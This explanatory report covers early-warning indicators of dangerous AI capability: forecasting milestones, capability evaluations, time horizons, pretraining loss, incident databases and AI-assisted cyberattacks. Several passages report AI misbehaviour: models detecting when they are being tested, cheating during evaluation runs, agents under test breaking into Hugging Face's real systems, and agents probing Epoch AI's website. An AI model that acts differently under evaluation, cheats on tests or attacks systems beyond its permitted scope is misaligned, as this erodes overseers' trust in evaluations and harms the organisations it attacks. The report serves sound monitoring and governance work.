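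An older list of warning signs also failed to match the order in which the capabilities arrived. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that proposed three "canaries": AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. The third spread around the world while driverless cars were still confined to certain places.

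*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, discusses how uneven AI abilities can be. A model can write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. A system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of domains may be close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent.

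Some dependencies are more certain because they follow from the task and so hold for any system that performs it. For example, an attacker cannot exploit a software flaw that nobody has found. Cremer and Whittlestone expect graphs of narrow, near-term applications to be more reliable than graphs of the route to human-level AI. Causal graphs are probably most useful for a particular pathway, such as the steps of a cyberattack, and least useful for intelligence in general.

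Putting milestones in the correct order still doesn't guarantee lead time. If a model can write an attack minutes after finding a flaw, finding the flaw gives almost no notice of the attack. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress, and suggest that future graphs include estimates of the time between milestones.

### What AI researchers would watch for

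A more recent study asked researchers about one event, the automation of AI research, which could speed up all other AI progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

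One interview question was which milestones might indicate that automation was causing a rapid acceleration or a fundamental shift in AI. In 22 transcripts, the interviewee discusses milestones or other evidence that would change their mind.

| Kind of answer | Times it occurred | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| Existence proofs | 5 | An AI system trains a smaller model with very little human help |
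| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Help to human researchers | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
| Secrecy | 2 | Companies keep their best models for their own research |

One participant also named the point at which people can no longer understand how a model works.

The counts are a poor guide to opinion across the field because only one in seven of those invited took part, the team found some of them through personal contacts, and one researcher developed the categories alone. The study is more useful as a collection of candidate signs.

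The interview study also stops at the first step of Cremer and Whittlestone's method, since nobody connected the answers in a graph. Still, the answers could be used to start one. Seventeen participants described a path from help with programming to autonomous research. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

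If they are right, judgement is the bottleneck, and coding ability will arrive well before any explosive acceleration. One participant proposed watching for models that get better at evaluating research ideas in unfamiliar areas, while coding came up eight times. A list ranked by number of mentions would therefore have put the likely bottleneck near the bottom, which is a good reason to draw the graph, even a rough one.

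### The search for a minimal set

Governments cannot watch every candidate warning sign. Sarma and colleagues ask which minimal set of capability indicators AI companies should report to regulators or trusted evaluators, but leave the answer to further research. They also leave open how detailed the reports should be, and how companies could report regularly without revealing trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. The risk of revealing such information is a reason to keep the set small.

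Their review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed and checked it. It recommends monitoring five areas:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- the share of AI research that AI systems do
- productivity and other economic effects
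- spending on computing power, and whether it still buys better models
- capabilities that matter for national security, such as hacking

Most of these indicators are relevant to a disagreement between forecasters. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, for example, people who expect current methods to stall would have a stronger case. One way to shorten the list, then, could be to drop any indicator that could not change anyone's mind. But an indicator that settles a disagreement between forecasters may still not help a health ministry decide what to do.

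Sarma and colleagues are wary of using indicators to trigger responses automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that people expected to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. They prefer to use indicators as prompts to reconsider plans. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

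### What makes a good warning sign

A good warning sign should meet five criteria. It should be early enough to leave time for action, and measurable enough that two competent teams would get the same result. It should be specific, so that it changes because of the risk in question and not for many other reasons. It should be hard to game. And it should be tied to a decision, because otherwise nobody has to do anything when it changes.

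Developers can game the tests used to evaluate their models. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the released model. They also note that leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years, as scores approach the maximum.

Here is how the criteria apply to two candidates, flexible memory and the automation of half of AI research.

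| Criterion | AI learns reliably from experience | AI does more than half of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Uncertain, since AI has advanced a long way without it | Probably, but the time left could be short if progress speeds up |
| Measurable | Partly, by comparing agents with and without their history | Only inside companies, and "half" has no agreed unit |
| Specific | No, it would improve almost every use of AI | Fairly, though routine code could inflate the share |
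| Hard to game | No, developers can train on published tests | No, companies choose what to count and may want to look more or less advanced |
| Tied to a decision | Not in the original proposal | Yes, to reconsider plans that assume slow progress |

The second candidate is better, mainly because it concerns a particular danger and is already tied to a decision. However, outsiders cannot see it, so a government would have to obtain the data before using it. Flexible memory could become more useful if it were tied to a decision too. A model that keeps learning after release may no longer behave as it did when testers examined it, so it would be sensible to require repeated tests of models in use.

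The criteria also conflict. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. A score on a named test is easy to check, but a company can pass or fail the test for reasons that have little to do with danger. Using several imperfect indicators together reduces this problem but makes the list longer.

### Who decides what to watch for

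Cremer and Whittlestone want warnings to open a public debate as well as inform experts. They seem to have put more weight on public debate as they developed the method. The abstract of the workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), mentions only governance and research priorities, while the 2021 paper has "democratic" in its title.

They argue that a few companies and government agencies now shape AI, while the people who bear its effects have little say. Treating forecasts as inevitable makes this worse by turning everyone else into bystanders. An early warning sign gives citizens something specific to discuss while the decisions are still open, for example in citizens' juries, deliberative polls or scenario exercises. Scholars call these methods participatory technology assessment. Non-experts often know things about how a technology works in daily life that its developers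 don't. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) makes a similar case about AI in nuclear facilities, where the current approach is purely technocratic and the public could help create alternatives.

There is little evidence that this works. Cremer and Whittlestone point to Taiwan, where an open consultation on technology policy attracted wide participation, but they present the benefits for AI as a hypothesis. They also warn about consultations that only legitimize a decision already made.

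Public participation may matter most before the experts begin, because someone must first choose which event to warn about, and the method doesn't say how. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that citizens could help choose it. Tigrinya-speaking patients might choose dangerous errors in medical translation, and a graph of the route to human-level AI would not produce an indicator for those errors.

Public debate is less suited to the moment when an alarm is raised. A citizens' jury takes months to organise, and nobody should publish the details of a serious software flaw before there is a fix. Even publishing a graph carries some risk, because developers could use it to choose which milestones to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that risk because they think society gains more from being able to discuss what is coming.

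## Which measurements show dangerous capabilities approaching?

An early-warning system depends on measuring dangerous abilities in actual models often enough to notice a change in time. Developers do most of this work, along with a few outside groups such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Some measurements test for a particular dangerous skill. Others track how fast AI is improving in general, which determines how long a warning will stay useful.

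### From a threat to a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training, releasing and securing models, and to keep policymakers informed. Google DeepMind, where many of them worked, presented the proposal as an early-warning system. A developer could test small or early models before a large training run and treat worrying results as a sign of what the larger model might do.

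Suppose testers worry that a small criminal group could use a model to shut down a hospital. They first ask security specialists what stops such groups today. The specialists might say that a group can get into one office computer but can't move from there to the servers that hold patient records. The testers build a practice network with the same obstacle and put a secret code on the last server, which a model can report only if it got there. They also time skilled people on the same network to learn how hard the task is.

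The model then gets the tools a criminal could give it, such as a command line and somewhere to keep notes. If it retrieves the code in 12 of 40 attempts, it scores 30 per cent. The testers compare this score with a threshold they fixed beforehand, perhaps 50 per cent, which is supposed to mark the point where the model would solve the group's problem. Specialists have to guess where that point lies, and their guess is usually the weakest part of the test. The test may also leave out difficulties that real criminals would face, such as people defending the network.

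High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that passes a test has the skill, but one that fails may have the skill and lack good tools or enough computing power. Low scores are also harder to trust now that recent models can increasingly tell one kind of test from another, as METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026.

Testing a model on software tasks takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first adjusts the model's tools on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't have the staff to test every important model.

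### A threshold below the danger level

Testers need to raise the alarm before a model is dangerous, so that there is time to respond. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) defines a "critical capability level" as the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company's early-warning evaluations use a lower "alert threshold", which a model should reach some time before the critical level.

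The alert threshold is set below the critical level because models are tested only periodically. Under the 2024 framework, the aim was to run new tests each time effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in refining a trained model. "Effective" computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware. The gap has to be large enough that a model just below the alert threshold in one round won't have passed the critical level by the next.

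In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind concluded that a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. This is how an alert threshold should work, although it depended on the company having set both levels sensibly.

If the alert threshold is too close to the dangerous level, a model can jump from harmless to dangerous between two tests, but if it is too far below, it produces alerts about models that are nowhere near dangerous, and people may start to ignore them. To set the threshold well, a developer needs some idea of how fast the relevant ability grows.

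### Time horizons

The best-known measure of that speed is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to their results, which in its simplest form is:

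probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time), and β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent with *h* = 16 hours and β = 1 should succeed on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80 per cent success rate would therefore say it has a four-hour horizon. But if one success in many attempts is enough to cause harm, even a 20 per cent success rate may matter.

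Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The figure now cited is four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

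The recent estimates are very uncertain. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even if the GPT-5 figure is exact, the doubling time could be anything from six weeks to eight months. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with few tasks that could show its upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

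METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected a lack of judgement to hold back automated AI research, so it is a good sign that METR has begun to measure this ability.

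Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without the usual assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the usual assumption held fairly well.

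### How much notice would a time horizon give?

A doubling time can be turned into a lead time. If *n* is the number of doublings left before a model reaches the danger level, *d* is the doubling time and *i* is the interval between tests, the lead time in the worst case is:

lead time = *n* × *d* − *i*

Suppose the alert threshold is 16 hours and the danger level is 64 hours. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 64 hours. Going from 16 to 64 hours takes two doublings, which is 8 months if the doubling time is four months and 14 months if it is seven. In the worst case, models pass 16 hours the day after a test and the testers don't find out until the next test.

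| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 64 hours | Lead time with tests every six months | Lead time with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | None | 1 month |

In the bottom row, six-monthly testers would discover that models had passed 16 hours two months after they had also passed 64.

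The same calculation also gives the alert threshold. If a government needs six months to prepare, tests happen every six months, and the doubling time is four months, the alert has to come three doublings early, at 8 hours. Testing more often would allow a higher threshold and fewer false alarms, but each round takes the testers a week or two.

Measurement error can easily exceed the gap between the illustrative alert threshold and the illustrative danger level. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, includes both, so an official couldn't tell from that result whether there were many months left or none. Until testers have enough long tasks, it would be safer to act on the upper end of the interval, though this would cause some unnecessary alerts.

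### Cyberattack and biology

Time horizons are weak evidence of any particular danger, so testers still need evaluations aimed at specific harms. Cyber capability is the easiest to test because cyberattacks take place entirely on computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The break-in was much stronger evidence of capability than a score on a practice network, but it was a late warning because a real attack had already happened.

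Biology is slower and harder to test. A model can answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be little help to a beginner doing the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning some to use AI models and the internet and the rest to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

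About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On one task, growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the other group succeeded, but this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success less likely or much more likely.

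The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because only about nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, but its results didn't come out until February 2026. If general capability doubles every four months, it would have more than doubled by then.

Developers have since become more cautious about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower biological and chemical threshold, which covers help with existing weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. Both judgements are compatible with the trial, because the models are newer and a company may take precautions without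 proof that a model would help a novice. Running a trial like Hong and colleagues' every few months with current models would be more useful than another written test.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI makes AI research faster, doubling times and every lead time in the table above will shrink. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating whether this was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

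METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, because models soon become too capable for any single benchmark to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method. It uses the scores of models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark to estimate how the two relate, so that old and new models can be placed on one scale. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

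That number depends on the method of analysis. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A faster rise also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

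Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets, and the public can't tell how much each reason mattered.

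METR published a separate review of Anthropic's statements about this risk in August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model can cross such a threshold while the danger is still small, which is when people should notice.

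OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at work for its own researchers. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at launching them (35 per cent).

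Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real, messy work. He has a strong case about the current level of capability. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, several months after METR's measurements on tidier tasks had passed 12 hours.

The case about speed is weaker. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 per cent success rate. His version is the better guide for someone worried about reliable automation, but the lower success rate matters more if the worry is an attacker who can try repeatedly.

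### Pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss over *N* pieces of text is the average of −ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the actual *i*th piece. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

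*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

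Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. A model at 0.76 would get there in roughly five to six months at the new rate, or about three to three and a half years at the old one. The lead time therefore depends almost entirely on which rate continues. Nobody knows what the capabilities would be, so a government could at best learn from the measure to expect something.

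OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed research came to fruition at once and that OpenAI had unused computing power to exploit. If so, part of the fall is catching up, and its pace should slow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility of a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

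Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Someone tracking only loss would therefore have missed the arrival of AI agents. In Mowshowitz's example, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, but METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period.

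But unlike the other measurements, loss lets developers forecast how strong a model will be before they finish training it, when they can still stop.

### What outsiders can see

Computing power is the only thing outsiders can sometimes measure before a model exists. They can estimate it by counting the chips in a data centre and multiplying by the chips' speed and running time. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 35 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

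Computing power becomes a less reliable indicator as developers find ways to get more from the same hardware, so a fixed limit catches fewer of the dangerous models over time. It would also have missed the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which did not come from faster growth in training computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to computing power for this reason.

Public benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but outsiders can run them only on models they can use. Progress can also appear to speed up on some benchmarks but not on others. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers began making models that reason at length before answering. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside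 tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Companies also withhold their strongest models for a while. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos followed by ordinary progress. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders with good methods could therefore have missed the acceleration because they lacked the most recent data.

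| Measurement | Who can see it | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing power | Developers exactly, outsiders by estimate | Before or during training | Misses better methods |
| Pretraining loss | Developers, unless they publish it | Before later training stages | Misses gains from those stages |
| Scores of unreleased models | Developers and invited testers | Before release | Companies decide what to share |
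| Public benchmarks and time horizons | Anyone with access to the model | Usually after release | Strong models reach the top of the scale |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Developers and invited testers | While the research is going on | No agreed unit |

Developers control most of the measurements that come early enough to prevent a release, though computing power is a partial exception. METR, for example, got its access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. OpenAI itself argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating AI development. Such a rule would have to specify the measurements quite closely, because a company free to choose between loss, benchmarks and the success of its own agents could report rapid acceleration or hardly any from the same year's work.

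## Which data show harm that is already spreading?

Governments can observe the effects of AI more easily than they can see inside the companies that build it. Evidence of these effects appears in news reports and in records of break-ins, software flaws, payrolls and bond sales. Most of these data are lagging indicators, which change only after harm has begun, rather than leading indicators, which change beforehand. They can still serve as warnings because a harm rarely reaches every country at the same time.

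### How the incident databases collect their cases

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD uses "hazard" more loosely than engineers do, to mean an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its entries automatically from the news. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these events each day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event's label changes if most of its articles are classified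 differently. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure looks right, because the monitor's total was about 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November, and it grew by about 29 a day over the next three weeks.

Entries in the monitor range from serious incidents to things that are hardly events. Those for 1 and 2 December include a break-in at Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, but also Elon Musk saying that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes. Another entry is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which dates from 2025. It probably appears because the software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage tends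 to enter the monitor as a new event.

The AI Incident Database is smaller and relies more on people. Anyone can report a harm or near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), and editors review the reports and number each incident. In mid-November 2026, the highest number on its front page was 1828. In that incident, AI agents belonging to Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit Epoch AI's website.

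The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity, so it adds no cases of its own. It has classified 1,600 incidents so far, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The results suggest that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that about half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video.

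The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the classification, in which two experts and eight language models each sorted the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed at least that well with the verdict the experts negotiated, but the experts had agreed so little that this was an easy standard to meet. Four models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The team then rewrote the instructions and got one model up to the human level, but on the same ten incidents. Until a planned larger test is done, a chart of severe incidents over time is only a rough guide.

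### More harm, more use or more news?

All these counts are rising. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. The database has since grown faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton counts 108 for the next three months. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and another 210 by mid-November, or about 60 a month, up from 34 a year earlier.

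Some of this is probably a real increase in harm, but the editors' interests also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the summer batch come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-made videos around an election there led him to work backwards through the local press. The same batch includes the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. Late additions like this one keep changing the figures for past years, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

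More use of AI would also produce more incidents, even if AI became no more dangerous. Dividing incidents by the number of users is one way to allow for this. Suppose that 700 million people used AI each week in autumn 2025 and 1 billion did in summer 2026, which are round numbers close to published estimates.

| | August–October 2025 | May–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incident numbers | 101 | 148 | +47% |
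| Per 100 million weekly users | 14.4 | 14.8 | +3% |
| The same, without the Kosovo cases | 14.4 | 13.3 | −8% |
| Per 100 million users, if each user now uses AI twice as much | 14.4 | 7.4 | −49% |

The same incidents can therefore suggest that harm is growing rapidly or that AI is becoming safer, depending on whether we count total harm or harm per use. The choice of measure should depend on its purpose. Someone deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to sell needs the harm per use, while a police force that has to help fraud victims needs the total. Dividing fraud losses by the number of AI users makes little sense anyway, because people who have never used AI can lose money to a cloned voice. Harm per use works best for something like driverless taxis, where the danger comes from the same journeys that are counted as use.

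The OECD divides by news coverage instead, and finds that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. This adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it can hide a real rise. If 30 of 1,000 daily AI stories are about harm, the share is 3 per cent. If stories about harm then rise to 45 while coverage of stock sales and new models doubles the total to 2,000, the share falls to 2.25 per cent. Journalists' attention also moves between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage grows for some, fades for others and comes in bursts for the rest.

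The three projects are better at showing officials that a particular kind of harm exists than at measuring its rate, which none of them can yet do reliably.

### What British and Japanese officials saw in autumn 2026

Official cyber statistics don't depend on journalists, but they have other problems. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in various sectors had described attacks with "autonomous offensive frameworks", programs that use a group of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a system. Developers wrote these programs for security testing, and some are free to download. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Some attacks had put services out of action or breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de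 ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

The link to AI is fairly firm here because the NCSC identified the tools, but the size of the rise is unknown. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions "several" incidents without giving a count, so the notice could describe a handful of cases or the known part of a much larger number.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Legitimate testers must account for some of them, but a weekly count could still be a leading indicator of attacks, since attackers have to set up the software before using it.

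The NCSC's annual statistics would have misled anyone who relied on them that autumn. In the year to 31 August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026). For the year before, Infosecurity Magazine gives 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant. Unless the definitions changed, nationally significant attacks fell by more than half. But the NCSC saw the rise begin in September, so these figures do not include it.

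Japan has more useful numbers because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. It received 303 in September and 163 in May, or about 10 and 5 a day, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. The regulator had recorded 1,256 cases in the whole previous fiscal year.

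This jump is visible only because the regulator published hacking cases separately. Japan had 19,417 personal data breaches of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports that many occurred when hospitals gave documents to the wrong patient or companies misdirected credit cards. If hacking had doubled that year, the overall total would have risen by only about 6 per cent.

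The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks. When intruders get into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have a breach to report. One break-in at Arcadia, which provides disaster information, may have exposed staff records from 22 of Japan's 47 prefectural police forces, according to The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan's police forces*. Shared suppliers may therefore account for part of the October jump, but probably not all of it, because a separate count by the MM Research Institute also more than doubled between September and October, to 193 incidents.

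The evidence that AI caused the rise is mostly circumstantial. The published figures don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others, and news reports link the rise to AI only tentatively. Nippon.com describes many of the breaches as "thought" to involve AI. In early October, *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks*, from the Jiji news agency, suggested only that AI may be contributing. The timing is consistent with a link to AI, since free attack tools spread in the same months and there was a rise in Britain too.

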